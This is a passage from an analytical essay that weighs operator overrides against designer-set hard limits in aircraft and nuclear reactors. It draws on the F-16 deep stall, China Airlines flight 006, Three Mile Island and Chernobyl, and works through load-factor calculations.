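The F-16 is an American fighter with hard limits in its flight computers. Rogers writes that General Dynamics, the manufacturer, had not predicted that the aircraft could settle into a *deep stall*, in which it stays at a very high angle of attack and the tail has too little power to bring the nose down. The computers limited the pilot's control too much to allow escape, and the last option was to eject. A later modification added a manual pitch override switch, which, according to FlightGlobal, lets the pilot move the tail without the flight-control system counteracting the input.

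Rogers cites nothing for the claim that the designers were surprised, but other evidence fits it. In the magazine Code One (1986), a pilot recalls an early deep stall in which the aircraft fell a thousand feet every three seconds at under 100 knots. Nobody had yet invented the override, and the pilot recovered with a parachute carried for spin tests. Citing recent mishaps, Lackey and Hadfield (1992) were still arguing in *Pitch Control Margin at High Angle of Attack* that designers needed numerical guidelines for how much nose-down control to keep in reserve on aircraft that, like the F-16, were built with reduced natural stability.

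Here too, it is safer to say that the designers "had not foreseen" the problem than that they "could not" have. In *Simulator study of stall/post-stall characteristics of a fighter airplane*, pilots flew a simulated fighter based on wind-tunnel tests of the F-16. The simulated aircraft resisted losing control sideways but was prone to losing control in pitch during rapid manoeuvres. Simulation could evidently expose this kind of weakness once engineers had the data and looked for it.

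The recovery drill shows why a limit could get in the way. Twin & Turbine (2022) describes four steps. The pilot lets go of the stick, holds the switch in its override position, and then moves the stick in time with the nose's rocking, both up and down, to make each swing larger. If the aircraft is still out of control at 10,000 feet, the pilot ejects. Half of that rocking means raising the nose of a stalled aircraft. A limit on angle of attack is designed to prevent this, and in almost every other situation it should.

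This is a much better case for the operator than Warsaw. Without an override, pilots lost aircraft they could have saved, or at least could have tried to save. The pilot in *Twin & Turbine* was not to blame for the deep stall, which happened during a planned test manoeuvre. That pilot was already falling through 13,000 feet, which at the rate given in *Code One* left about nine seconds before ejection.

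Nine seconds is enough time to carry out four memorised steps, but not to invent them. FlightGlobal reports that when a test team flew F-16s with large uneven loads and pods at the engine inlet, the existing deep-stall procedure proved inadequate, and the team twice had to use the spin parachute. The team then developed a procedure that used the same switch but held the stick neutral. A pilot who had met that spin before then would have followed the old procedure and probably not recovered. An F-16 pilot who uses the override is mostly carrying out a second design, which engineers and test pilots worked out after the first one failed, and applies their own judgement to the timing.

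### China Airlines flight 006, 1985

The argument for exceeding a structural limit relies on one flight, China Airlines flight 006. C. E. Billings wrote in *Aviation Automation* that airline pilots may on rare occasions need control up to or beyond normal structural limits, and Rogers cites the flight as the example of this.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes a flight that was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when the outer engine on its right wing lost thrust. The autopilot had no control of the rudder, so it kept the aircraft level by turning the control wheel to the left. As the aircraft slowed, this took more and more wheel, until the autopilot reached the end of its range and the aircraft began to roll right. The captain was watching the airspeed, and by the time he disconnected the autopilot the bank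 had reached 64 degrees. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived, at one point with its nose nearly 70 degrees below the horizon.

No computer limited the load factor on this aircraft. During the descent the recorder registered peaks of 4.8 g and 5.1 g, about twice the 2.5 g for which manufacturers design airliners. The loads tore off large outer sections of the tailplane and bent the wings permanently upwards by two or three inches. The crew landed at San Francisco. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

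So the aircraft survived loads that a hard limit would have forbidden, but this does not show that the loads saved it. They peaked at about 30,500 and 19,000 feet, and the aircraft was still out of control after both peaks. After the second, it slowed to below 110 knots, less than its stalling speed of about 155 knots. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon.

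The speeds then show how hard he can have pulled. At 180 knots, the speed at which the aircraft left the cloud, the wing could produce at most (180/155)² ≈ 1.35 g. At 221 knots, the speed recorded once it had begun to climb again, the figure is about 2.0 g. A 2.5 g limit would not have interfered with the part of the recovery that worked. The earlier, harder pulls may have stopped the dive from becoming faster and deeper, in which case the captain might have needed them to reach the horizon with height to spare. The recorder lost too much data during the dive to settle this. (How much height a harder pull saves in general is a calculation for a later section.)

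The NTSB blamed the emergency on the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and cited over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. More than three minutes passed between the loss of thrust and the loss of control. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, and those crews had continued without incident.

The flight is also a problem for premise 2, because the pilots were on the scene with the information they needed and rejected it. Both thought that their attitude indicators, the instruments that show how the aircraft is tilted, had failed. The NTSB found no evidence of a failure and concluded that the pilots had most likely become disoriented and could not believe what they saw.

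John Lauber of Airbus told Aviation Today that an A340 would not have entered the dive, because its low-speed protection would have stopped the autopilot from holding altitude and let the aircraft descend to gain speed. This may be optimistic, because the Boeing was still at 221 knots, well above its normal stalling speed, when its bank reached 64 degrees. A limit on bank angle might have helped more. But Lauber was right to consider what happened before the dive. A fair comparison is between whole aircraft, with all their limits or with none, and cannot be based on a single pull-out.

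### Whether operators would use an override well

The main objection to the safety argument is that unforeseen situations show some override would be valuable, but not that operators would use it well, and the operator-first rule needs both. Designers cannot build an override that works only in situations they failed to foresee, so a pilot who can exceed a limit when it is wrong can also exceed it in all the cases where it is right.

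There is also reason to expect pilots to judge poorly when they reach a limit. According to Aviation Today, an airline pilot can in theory go through a career rarely exceeding 1.25 g. Pilots mostly reach a limit because something has already gone wrong, and at Warsaw and over the Pacific, the pilots' misreading of events was a large part of the problem. An override would have given the final decision to pilots who, though experienced, were judging poorly at the time.

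Inagaki and Sheridan use a standard division in which a person has to notice the critical facts, understand what they mean, and predict what will happen next. The Warsaw crew noticed the wind change but did not work out how it would affect their landing distance. The captain of flight 006 did not notice the bank at first, and misunderstood it when he did. Premise 2 is true of the operator's position, which offers information that no designer had, but it does not establish that the operator will use that information to make a better decision.

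Rogers proposed a button on the Airbus sidestick that would raise the load-factor limit from 2.5 g to 3 g, and to 3.5 g with a second press. Lauber replied that another half g could take a pilot from the edge of a stall into a full one. That seems right only if the button also released the angle-of-attack limit, because raising the load-factor limit alone would leave the stall protection working.

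His other reply, that pilots would need training to use the button and there were no data to base it on, is harder to answer. Designers who understand a situation well enough to train pilots for it can often change the limit instead, as Airbus did after Warsaw. If they do not understand it, the pilot will press the button untrained, in a region of flight that few pilots have come near even in practice.

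Operator-first advocates have two answers, and I think both are sound, though neither fully justifies the rule. The first is that an override can be a reasonable remedy even for a known problem. The F-16's engineers knew about the deep stall by the time they gave pilots an override switch and a drill. The second is that an untrained decision is likely to be good enough when the limit guards against a smaller harm than the one the operator is facing, and the operator can tell which harm is greater. An MD-90 pilot sliding towards the end of an icy ramp does not need test-flight data to decide that stopping matters more than protecting the engines. This second answer does not extend to exceeding 2.5 g, which may cause the loss of the aircraft.

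The safety argument therefore supports particular overrides, case by case. It does not support an override for every limit.

### Responsibility and the means to affect the outcome

Premise 4 might seem to avoid the objection, because it does not depend on how well operators perform. On this view, if pilots must answer for what happens to an aircraft, they are entitled to the means of affecting it, whether or not they use them wisely.

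The law appears to support giving the operator priority. Under US regulation 14 CFR 91.3, as Rogers quotes it, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation. Billings asked whether a pilot whose control is limited by software has full authority to do whatever is necessary to avoid a collision. Rogers thinks that because the pilot is legally, morally and ultimately responsible, the pilot should be allowed to reach or exceed the aircraft's limits in a dire emergency.

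But the regulation does not mention protective limits, and the FAA, which administers it, approved the hard load-factor limits on the A380 and A350. A pilot's authority has always been limited to what the designer provided. Rogers himself points out that the controls on conventional aircraft have mechanical stops, so a pilot cannot demand 90 degrees of elevator. He could answer that a software limit, unlike a mechanical stop, withholds something the aircraft could do. That difference is real, but its importance is a question of safety and performance that the words "final authority" do not settle.

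Article 13.1 of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, in the version that Inagaki and Sheridan quote, requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, so that they can exercise proper care and perform "all maneuvers required" of them. Inagaki and Sheridan observe that if this means the human must always be in control, a car may not brake or block a lane change on its own. The wording supports a narrower priority for the driver, because it protects control for the sake of care and of manoeuvres that the situation requires. A system that wrongly blocked a swerve around a child would put the driver in breach of the article, while one that stopped the driver from steering into a faster car would be blocking a manoeuvre that no situation required.

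Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to disregard, override or stop them. The duties for such systems apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, after the delay described in the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

A deeper problem with premise 4 is that it requires only that responsibility and control match. If they don't, one can fix the mismatch by giving the operator either more control or less responsibility. A designer who fits a hard limit can take responsibility for the times it wrongly blocks the operator. Rogers comes close to conceding this when he discusses airlines that cap engine thrust. He writes that if an accident showed that the missing thrust would have made the difference, lawyers would have a strong case for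 a negligent decision by the manufacturer or the airline. In that case, someone other than the pilot is already answering for the limit. To support the operator-first rule, premise 4 needs the further claim that the operator ought to bear all the responsibility, which is close to what the argument was meant to prove.

Human-centred automation, the school of design associated with Billings, holds that people must be in command because they bear responsibility for safety. Inagaki and Sheridan reply that being in command is not enough to make someone responsible. An operator may understand a situation perfectly and still have too little time to act. They argue that it may not be wise to blame that person for an accident merely because the designers gave them full authority. In their view, an operator must also have the time and ability to use that authority.

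The accidents support this. The captain of flight 006 had authority, training and more than three minutes to act, so the NTSB's criticism of him is fair. If the Warsaw crew had had an override switch and found it after four seconds, they would have had complete authority over the spoilers and reversers, but the aircraft would still have run off the end of the runway. An investigator could then have blamed the crew, rather than the designer, for failing to use the means available to them, even though the switch would have done little to protect the passengers.

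Designers have an incentive to make that trade, and they can cite premise 4 as a respectable reason for it. But the premise establishes only two narrower points. Nobody should blame an operator for harm that a hard limit prevented them from avoiding. Also, a designer who wants to pass responsibility to the operator has to supply an override that a person can find, understand and use in the time the emergency allows.

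## The argument for giving the designer's limit priority

An operator has to work out what is wrong before making good use of an override, and defenders of the designer-first rule start with hazards that don't allow time for that. If the largest coolant pipe in a pressurised-water reactor breaks, most of the water can leave the core in about half a minute. Defenders add that operators under stress may hold a confident but false picture of the machine, and that pressure from schedules, budgets and superiors may sway a person without changing a limit set in advance. They also point out that many limits protect people who never agreed to the risks the operator takes.

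All four premises could be true of a limit set in the wrong place, so the argument also depends on how good the limit is. Nuclear power is a demanding test of the argument. Designers there have applied the rule extensively, and at both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl the operators had turned down or switched off some of the protection.

### How a reactor protection system works

A reactor produces heat through a chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. *Tripping* the reactor means stopping the chain reaction, usually by dropping in control rods that absorb neutrons. The fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay, at about 6% of full power at first and about 1% a few hours later. So besides tripping the reactor, the protection system has to start emergency cooling if the ordinary cooling has failed.

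Sensors measure quantities such as pressure, temperature, coolant flow and the number of neutrons. Each measuring channel compares its reading with a *setpoint*, the value at which protection should start. In *Appendix 7.1-B Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std 279* (2015), a draft revision, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells its reviewers to check the margins on both sides of the setpoint. It should be far enough from normal operation that the system rarely acts needlessly, and far enough short of the safety limit that protection begins before the reactor gets there.

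The system then combines the channels' readings. *Engineered Safety Features*, part of the design documents for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, describes how the system starts emergency cooling only when a required combination of readings has passed the setpoints. Many reactors measure each important quantity with four channels and act when any two agree. Suppose each channel independently has a 1% chance of missing a real hazard and a 1% chance of giving a false alarm. The system fails to act only if at least three channels miss the hazard, which has a probability of about 4 × 0.01³, or four in a million. It trips needlessly only if at least two channels give false alarms together, which has a probability of about 6 × 0.01², or six in ten thousand. With a single channel, each error would have a probability of one in a hundred.

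These figures hold only if the channels fail independently. The two frozen vanes on the A320 near Perpignan did not fail independently, and they outvoted the correct one. The NRC's *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) raises a similar concern about digital protection systems, in which one programming error can defeat several channels at once.

When enough channels signal a trip, circuit breakers cut the power to the devices holding up the control rods, and the rods fall. A power failure has the same effect. The NRC guidance recommends this arrangement, in which a trip system that loses power or is disconnected will normally shut the reactor down. Emergency cooling equipment has no such obvious safe state, and designers often choose to leave a pump or valve in the state it was in before the failure.

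Designers can place a reactor's trip setpoints cautiously and accept some unnecessary trips, because a needless trip usually just costs the owner some electricity sales. The designers of the A330's limits lacked this advantage, since a pilot cannot stop the aircraft in flight to think.

### What operators may stop once it has started

Clause 5.2 of IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has begun, whether automatically or by hand. An operator must then take deliberate action to return the system to normal. US rules make the 1991 edition compulsory for applications filed since May 1999, according to the NRC, while many older plants may follow its predecessor, IEEE 279.

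Designers meet the requirement with a *seal-in*, a circuit that keeps the command on after the original signal ends. If pressure dips below the setpoint and recovers a second later, the trip still finishes. The NRC allows a delay before the seal-in takes hold so that the system can confirm that the command is valid.

The requirement does not give the designer permanent priority, because the same clause lets designers provide for "deliberate operator interventions" and for devices that protect the equipment. Engineers also disagreed about its wording. Heil (1986), in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action*, reports that during the ballot on the 1980 edition, some asked whether requiring an operator to restore the system meant that the system could never stop by itself. The drafters changed the text in response. The clause reliably prevents a passing signal or an accidental touch from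 ending a protective action halfway. Whether it also prevents an operator from deliberately ending one depends on the controls the designer has provided.

Other rules cover how long a plant must be protected without any action by its operators. German rules require designers to automate any protective action that the plant will need in the first 30 minutes. In the United States, designers use ANS-58.8, a standard that sets minimum response times. According to the abstract published by GlobalSpec, a safety analysis may count on an operator's action only if the design allows at least the minimum time for it. These rules cover when operators need not act, so an operator who sees something to do after five minutes is still free to try it.

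Operators have much more freedom to start protection than to stop it. In 1973 *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, from the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, called for manual controls that depend on as little equipment as possible. It also required an action begun by hand to run to completion. The Salem plant in New Jersey needed such controls in February 1983, when both trip breakers failed to open on an automatic signal on two days and operators shut the reactor down manually, as the NRC's *Issue 75* records. The cause was wear from poor maintenance. Salem is a strong argument against relying on automatic equipment alone, but it does not support letting operators override a safety limit, because the operators there were carrying out the shutdown that the designers' limit required.

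Designers also rank their own limits. An emergency diesel generator has trips that stop it before it damages itself, but damaging the generator matters less than leaving the reactor without power. According to the NRC's *Issue 110*, as many as nine of these trips may be bypassed when the generator starts in an emergency. An alarm still sounds if the generator reaches one of the limits, and the designers must leave the operator enough time to decide how to respond. As with the thrust restriction on the MD-90, the limit that protects only the machine has lower priority.

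### Hazards that develop too quickly

When a hazard develops quickly, a warning may not be enough. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that people need time to interpret warnings and sometimes ignore them. They write that if a computer could always identify the appropriate action, it would be almost obvious that it should be allowed to block inappropriate ones. They reject that assumption because the computer can also misjudge the situation.

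Even with a reliable computer, the premise does not fully justify the designer-first rule. It shows why protection must start without waiting for a person, and perhaps why nobody should be able to stop it for a while. It gives no reason for a limit to hold after the operators have had half an hour to study the instruments and call for help. A reactor accident may last for days, so its operators can have that time. Pilots of an airliner close to a hillside do not, and a hard limit can help them by making a hurried, crude pull on the controls more consistent.

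A defender of the rule can answer that time helps only if people use it to correct their first impression. The accident at Three Mile Island is the best-documented evidence on whether they do.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's coolant, a relief valve opened to release it, and within seconds the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and coolant began to escape. A light on the control panel went out because the electrical command to open the valve had ended, but the operators took this as a sign that the valve was shut.

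Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the high-pressure injection pumps, which delivered about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. No instrument showed how much water was in the reactor itself, so the operators judged this from the level in the *pressurizer*, a tank connected to the coolant loop that normally has a cushion of steam at the top. That level was rising. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, or "go solid", because without the steam a small change in temperature can cause a large jump in pressure. A few minutes after injection began, they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

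The level reading was probably accurate. The leak was at the top of the pressurizer, so water moved up into the tank while steam formed elsewhere in the loop, and the tank could look full as the reactor lost coolant. The pressure was a better sign of a leak because it was falling while the coolant temperature stayed steady, but the operators took more than four hours to realise their mistake. By then much of the core had been uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged.

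The commission that President Carter appointed under the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the water injection. The automatic system injected water in response to low pressure, which was the right response whatever the cause, so it did not need to detect the stuck valve. An operator who tries to explain every reading may respond less well than a simple circuit that acts only on the most important one.

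That is good evidence for the premise about false pictures, but stress explains only part of the error. In September 1977 a relief valve had also stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators had cut back injection. That reactor was at low power and was not damaged. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer saw the danger and proposed clearer instructions, but they did not reach the Three Mile Island operators in time. The President's Commission also found that the plant's managers and engineers had difficulty analysing events, and that the NRC had focused mainly on large pipe breaks rather than small leaks.

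The operators were therefore following an instruction, decided in advance, not to let the pressurizer fill, as well as using their own judgement. That instruction conflicted with the pumps' automatic action, which had also been decided in advance, and people with months to think had left the conflict in place. A designer can reasonably claim that the automatic action was better than the training, but not that the designers as a group understood the problem correctly.

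Heavy automation may also make operators more likely to misunderstand the state of the plant. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a research report for the NRC, list loss of awareness, complacency and weakened manual skills among the problems of highly automated systems. They also describe how some designers automate whatever they can and leave operators the remaining tasks, whether or not those tasks make a sensible job. If hard limits contribute to poor judgement in this way, designers can't use that poor judgement as an independent reason for the limits. This objection applies less to a reactor trip, since operators seldom need to practise working without one, than to automation that runs the plant every day.

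The regulator's response to the accident was a compromise. Between April and July 1979 it issued nine bulletins to plants, and the NRC's *Task II.K* describes a programme to change emergency procedures and operator training. Bulletin 79-05A, sent that April to plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, came close to a rule on when operators may not intervene. If low pressure had started the injection pumps, operators had to leave them running until the low-pressure pumps had taken over and conditions had been stable for 20 minutes. They could also stop them after 20 minutes if the coolant was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below boiling point, but had to restart them if it later came closer to boiling than that.

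The second condition required operators to look at temperature and pressure together, which the crew at Three Mile Island had failed to do. The NRC could have asked for pumps that nobody could turn down, but continued injection of cold water at high pressure can put severe stress on a hot steel reactor vessel. At some point, an operator may therefore be right to reduce the flow.

### Limits as a commitment against pressure

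A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns nearly a million dollars a day. An operator who shuts it down on a doubtful reading must justify the lost revenue to people who were not in the control room. An automatic trip relieves the operator of the decision. A manager also has less reason to pressure an operator who cannot prevent the shutdown.

This makes a hard limit a kind of commitment. The designer decides what risk is acceptable when no particular day's production is at stake, and makes that decision hard to reverse. How well the commitment holds depends on the procedure for bypassing the limit. Reactor operators do bypass some trips legitimately, for example during start-up, when normal readings would otherwise shut the plant down. Under IEEE 279, the system must remove such a bypass automatically once the plant leaves those conditions. The NRC staff read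 this to mean that the operator "shall have no role in such removal". They also expect locks or alarms on the equipment and reject test procedures in which staff disconnect wires while the reactor is at power.

A limit can still move pressure elsewhere without reducing it. Managers under the same financial strain may postpone maintenance, so a trip may not work when the plant needs it. Designers also have budgets and deadlines, and a compromise they make will affect every day of operation, while an operator's affects one. Pressure is therefore a reason to give designers priority only if somebody independent reviews the limit and any later change to it.

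Operators can also resist pressure. At Fukushima in March 2011, senior company staff told the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop pumping seawater into a damaged reactor because the prime minister's office had not yet approved it. He announced the order aloud after privately telling his workers to ignore it. The case did not involve a protective limit, but it counts against any general claim that people on the spot give in to pressure.

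### Chernobyl, 1986

The Chernobyl accident seems at first to support hard limits. On 25 April 1986, staff at Unit 4 were preparing to test whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the pumps until the diesel generators started. The grid controller asked them to postpone the shutdown, and the delay of about nine hours pushed the test into the night. The reactor's power then fell almost to zero. The operators raised it to 200 megawatts of heat, well below the 700 planned for the test, and had to withdraw most of the control rods to keep it there. They went ahead with the test, and the reactor exploded at about 1.24 the next morning.

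The first international account of the Chernobyl accident came from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advised the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its 1986 report, INSAG-1, relied on information Soviet officials had presented in Vienna that August. It stressed the operators' violations. They had isolated the emergency cooling system and blocked several automatic trips, including one that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped. According to INSAG-1, this trip would have saved the reactor.

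INSAG revised its view in 1992, in INSAG-7, after Soviet specialists released more information. Some of the supposed violations had not broken any rule. For example, the operating instructions did not forbid running at less than 700 megawatts, and they allowed the operators to block the turbine trip at low power. Isolating the emergency cooling had not affected the outcome. INSAG-7 gave much more weight to two design faults. One was that in this type of reactor, the RBMK, the chain reaction speeds up as cooling water turns to steam, and at low power this effect was strong enough to make the reactor unstable.

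The other fault was in the shutdown system. Each control rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing section. When a rod was fully withdrawn, water filled the space beneath the graphite in the lowest part of the core. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the first movement of the rods could speed up the chain reaction at the bottom of the core before the absorbing sections arrived to slow it. Full insertion took about 18 seconds. An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button 36 seconds into the test, the power surged within seconds, and the reactor was destroyed.

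INSAG-1's claim that the turbine trip would have prevented the explosion now looks doubtful. The trip would have sent the same rods into the core 36 seconds earlier, when the reactor was somewhat less unstable. That might have prevented the explosion or only made it happen sooner.

The operators had broken one important limit by keeping the equivalent of only about eight control rods in the core, when the rules required at least 15. But this limit was only a written instruction, which no protection system enforced. The instruments showed the figure only after a delay, and nobody had told the operators that the shutdown system became dangerous with too few rods inserted. The design organisation had reason to know this, because engineers starting up another RBMK at Ignalina, in Lithuania, had observed the effect in 1983. Three years later, the promised changes had not reached Chernobyl.

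INSAG-7 still counted the operators' conduct as a major part of the cause, along with a poor safety culture among the designers and regulators. The operators continued the test in conditions that the test plan did not cover, so the premise about pressure still holds after the revision. An automatic trip on the number of inserted rods, fitted in advance, could have ended the test while the core was more stable, regardless of the grid controller's demands or the test schedule.

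The harder lesson for the designer-first rule is that a designer's protective action can itself be the hazard. At Chernobyl the operators finally followed that rule and activated the reactor's shutdown system. Requiring the shutdown to run to completion would not have helped them. An override would not have helped either, because they had no way to discover the fault in time. The designers had to fix the problem, and afterwards they altered the rods, made shutdown faster and required operators to keep more rods in the core. They also made it harder to disable protection while a reactor was running, which was the lesson of the earlier account.

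### People who never accepted the operator's risk

The moral argument for giving the designer's limit priority is that a reactor operator who exceeds it mostly risks other people's lives and homes, whereas a racing driver or test pilot may choose to exceed a limit at their own risk. The people put at risk have a claim to a limit that does not depend on who is on duty. In 1986, more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes around Chernobyl because of a test that none of them had agreed to.

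Bystanders consented to neither the operator's judgement nor the designer's, and a system that wrongly blocks the operator can injure them just as an operator who wrongly crosses a limit can. The passengers at Warsaw had not agreed to the crew's approach speed or to the logic that locked out the reversers. Bystanders have reason to want whichever rule leaves them safer, but their lack of consent does not show which rule that is.

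People put at risk by a decision they had no part in can reasonably ask that someone answerable to them review it first. A regulator can spend months studying the evidence for a safety limit and hearing objections, but cannot review an operator's decision in the control room before it takes effect. Soviet residents got little from this advantage because the review failed. Where only the operator is at risk, this argument gives the designer no reason to insist on the limit, though the limit may still be wise.

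### The exception for emergencies

Since 1983, the US federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) has allowed a nuclear plant to take reasonable action that departs from its licence conditions or *technical specifications*, the detailed operating limits attached to the licence. The plant may do this only in an emergency, when the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety" and there is no obvious action within the rules that would give adequate or equivalent protection.

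Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the action before anyone takes it. The NRC licenses senior operators to direct other operators as well as to work the controls. At a plant that has permanently shut down, a certified fuel handler may approve the action instead. The plant does not need the NRC's permission first, but it must report the departure as soon as practical and within an hour.

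The exception reflects the same concern as O'Hara and Higgins's argument that plants still need people for events that designers did not foresee. It also addresses the argument about pressure fairly well, because a manager cannot use it to protect production, and the senior operator who approves a departure knows that the regulator will hear of it almost at once.

Invoking paragraph (x) is different from overriding an automatic trip. It changes what the staff may lawfully do, not how the protection system works. A senior operator's approval does not release a seal-in or lift fallen rods. The two can overlap. The technical specifications require the protection system to be in working order, so disabling part of it could be a departure that needs the exception. Even then, the operators could use only the switches and procedures that the plant has, and paragraph (x) does not require designers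 to provide any.

The approval requirement is also weak protection against a mistaken diagnosis, because the senior operator is usually in or near the same control room, reading the same instruments. At Three Mile Island the shift supervisor held a senior operator's licence, and he too misunderstood what was happening to the reactor.

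## What the operator, the designer and the protection system can each assess

Whose judgement should prevail depends partly on what each party is able to find out. "Is this demand safe?" is really four questions:

1. Where does the physical boundary lie?
2. Is the machine near it?
3. What happens if the machine crosses it?
4. Would obeying the limit be worse?

The designer usually knows best where the boundary of safe operation lies. Engineers can find it with wind tunnels and test flights, and by loading structures until they break, while a pilot who looked for it in service might crash. Designers also know the most about what happens beyond the boundary, because they have test results and failure records from many machines. They know less about that region than about conditions inside the boundary, though, because they test it less.

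The protection system is usually best at detecting that the machine is near its safety limits, because it reads its sensors many times a second without lapses in attention. In July 2012 an Air France A321 lost speed on its approach to Paris without the crew noticing, and the angle-of-attack protection engaged. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), a report by France's accident investigators, lists no damage. But the system relies only on its sensors. A pilot is slower but can compare a reading with evidence the computers do not use, such as the horizon or the weather.

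The operator usually knows most about whether obeying a limit would be worse than exceeding it, because that depends on what the operator is trying to do and what is in the way. A load-factor limiter does not account for a hill ahead. An infusion pump can compare a dose with a table of dose limits, but the table may not show that a patient has taken the drug for months and tolerates more of it than most people.

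Both simple rules leave some questions to a party that is not the best able to answer them. The operator-first rule depends on the operator knowing where the boundary is and what lies beyond it. Under the designer-first rule, the designer has to decide, perhaps years in advance, that obeying the limit will be better, and can do so reliably only if the answer is nearly always the same.

### Why stalling differs from overstressing

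Stalling an aircraft almost never helps the pilot. Lift grows with the angle of attack up to the critical angle and then falls, so a pilot who pulls back near the ground to clear a hill or soften a landing loses lift by going past that angle. The designer can say this without knowing anything about the hill or the runway. There are exceptions, such as the F-16 pilot who has to raise the nose of a stalled aircraft to rock it free. Airbus also generally sets its largest permitted angle below the one that gives maximum lift, so pilots cannot use all the lift available.

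A load-factor limit more often prevents a useful manoeuvre. At a given speed, a higher load factor bends the flight path more sharply, so a pilot who pulls harder out of a dive levels off at a greater height. US rules also require the structure to withstand at least 3.75 g without failing, which is 50% more than the 2.5 g design load.

Rogers argued that the reserve could be larger towards the end of a flight, when the aircraft is lighter. An A320 that weighs 169,750 pounds at take-off needs 424,375 pounds of lift to pull 2.5 g. With the 50% reserve, that becomes about 636,560 pounds. If the structure can carry this much at any weight, an A320 that has burned fuel until it weighs 130,000 pounds could reach

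(2.5 × 1.5 × 169,750) / 130,000 ≈ 4.9 g

However, Rogers added that engineering analysis did not support this figure, citing a conversation with Alain Garcia, Airbus' senior vice-president for engineering. The rules required the aircraft to withstand only 3.75 g, whatever its fuel load.

The rest is not a safe assumption, because the calculation treats the load on every part as proportional to the aircraft's total weight. An engine weighs the same at the end of a flight as at the start, so its mountings would carry about 30% more load at 4.9 g than at 3.75 g. Airliners also keep much of their fuel in the wings, where its weight partly counteracts the upward bending caused by lift. Burning that fuel reduces the lift the aircraft needs but also removes some of this relief, so the bending load at the wing root falls proportionally less than the total weight.

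A pilot in a dive could not work any of this out. The designer could, but according to Rogers had not done the analysis. Rogers recommended research on a limiter that would vary the permitted load factor with weight, speed and balance. A lighter aircraft could then pull harder if the structure allowed it, without the pilot having to guess.

### How much height a harder pull saves

How much a pilot gains by exceeding 2.5 g depends mainly on how steep the dive is. Suppose the aircraft is flying with its wings level at a constant speed V, and the pilot applies a load factor n instantly and holds it until the flight path is level. The path then curves upwards at a rate of g(n − cos γ)/V, where γ is the dive angle at that moment. Adding up the height lost between the initial dive angle γ₀ and level flight gives

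h = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ₀)/(n − 1)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 300 knots, the upper end of the range Rogers gives for a descent from cruise, V²/g is about 7,970 feet. (This treats 300 knots as the true speed through the air. At altitude the true speed would be higher than the speed shown on the instruments.)

| Initial dive angle | Height lost at 2.5 g (ft) | Height lost at 3.75 g (ft) | Height saved (ft) | Delay that cancels the saving (s) |
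|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 180 | 100 | 80 | 0.6 |
| 30° | 680 | 380 | 300 | 1.2 |
| 60° | 2,290 | 1,330 | 960 | 2.2 |

Pulling 3.75 g reduces the height lost by a little over 40% in each case. For an aircraft already in a steep dive near the ground, that could decide whether anyone survives. Rogers was right that a pilot who is pulling 2.5 g in an undamaged aircraft, and is still about to hit the ground, would have good reason to want more.

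The table's assumptions favour the override, however. A pilot who aims for 3.75 g is aiming for the load at which the rules allow the structure to break, and usually has no instrument that shows g. A smaller increase, to 3 g, would save about 165 feet in a 30° dive. Real recoveries also lose more height than these figures suggest, because the load takes time to build and a diving aircraft may gain speed. In Rogers' simulated upset of a Boeing 727, the pull peaked at 3.5 to 4 g and the aircraft still lost more than 5,000 feet.

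The last column of the table supports the hard limit. In a 30° dive at 300 knots the aircraft descends about 250 feet every second, so a pilot who hesitates for 1.2 seconds loses everything the harder pull would have gained. Rogers himself notes that on conventional airliners, pilots' concern about overstressing the aircraft can delay a recovery or make it too gentle. A pilot who knows the computers will limit the pull to 2.5 g has no such reason to hold back. An override that took effect only after a deliberate extra action, such as pressing a button, would keep this benefit better than removing the limit.

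The 2.5 g limit hardly matters in an ordinary terrain escape. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute at 300 knots is on a slope of less than 3°, and by the same formula, pulling 3.75 g instead of 2.5 g saves about 3 feet. The A330 and 777 in the 1999 flights must have lost most of their height while the pull was still building up. The designer can therefore say in advance that exceeding 2.5 g is nearly useless in a gentle descent but potentially valuable in a steep dive. The A330's pitch and bank limits, when working, also make steep dives less likely.

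### Correct sensors and a wrong prediction at Bilbao

On the night of 7 February 2001, the angle-of-attack limit prevented the crew of an Iberia A320 from levelling off before touchdown at Bilbao, although the sensors were working and the aircraft was not close to a stall. Yet this should be the easiest limit to defend if designers can set a good general rule for preventing stalls.

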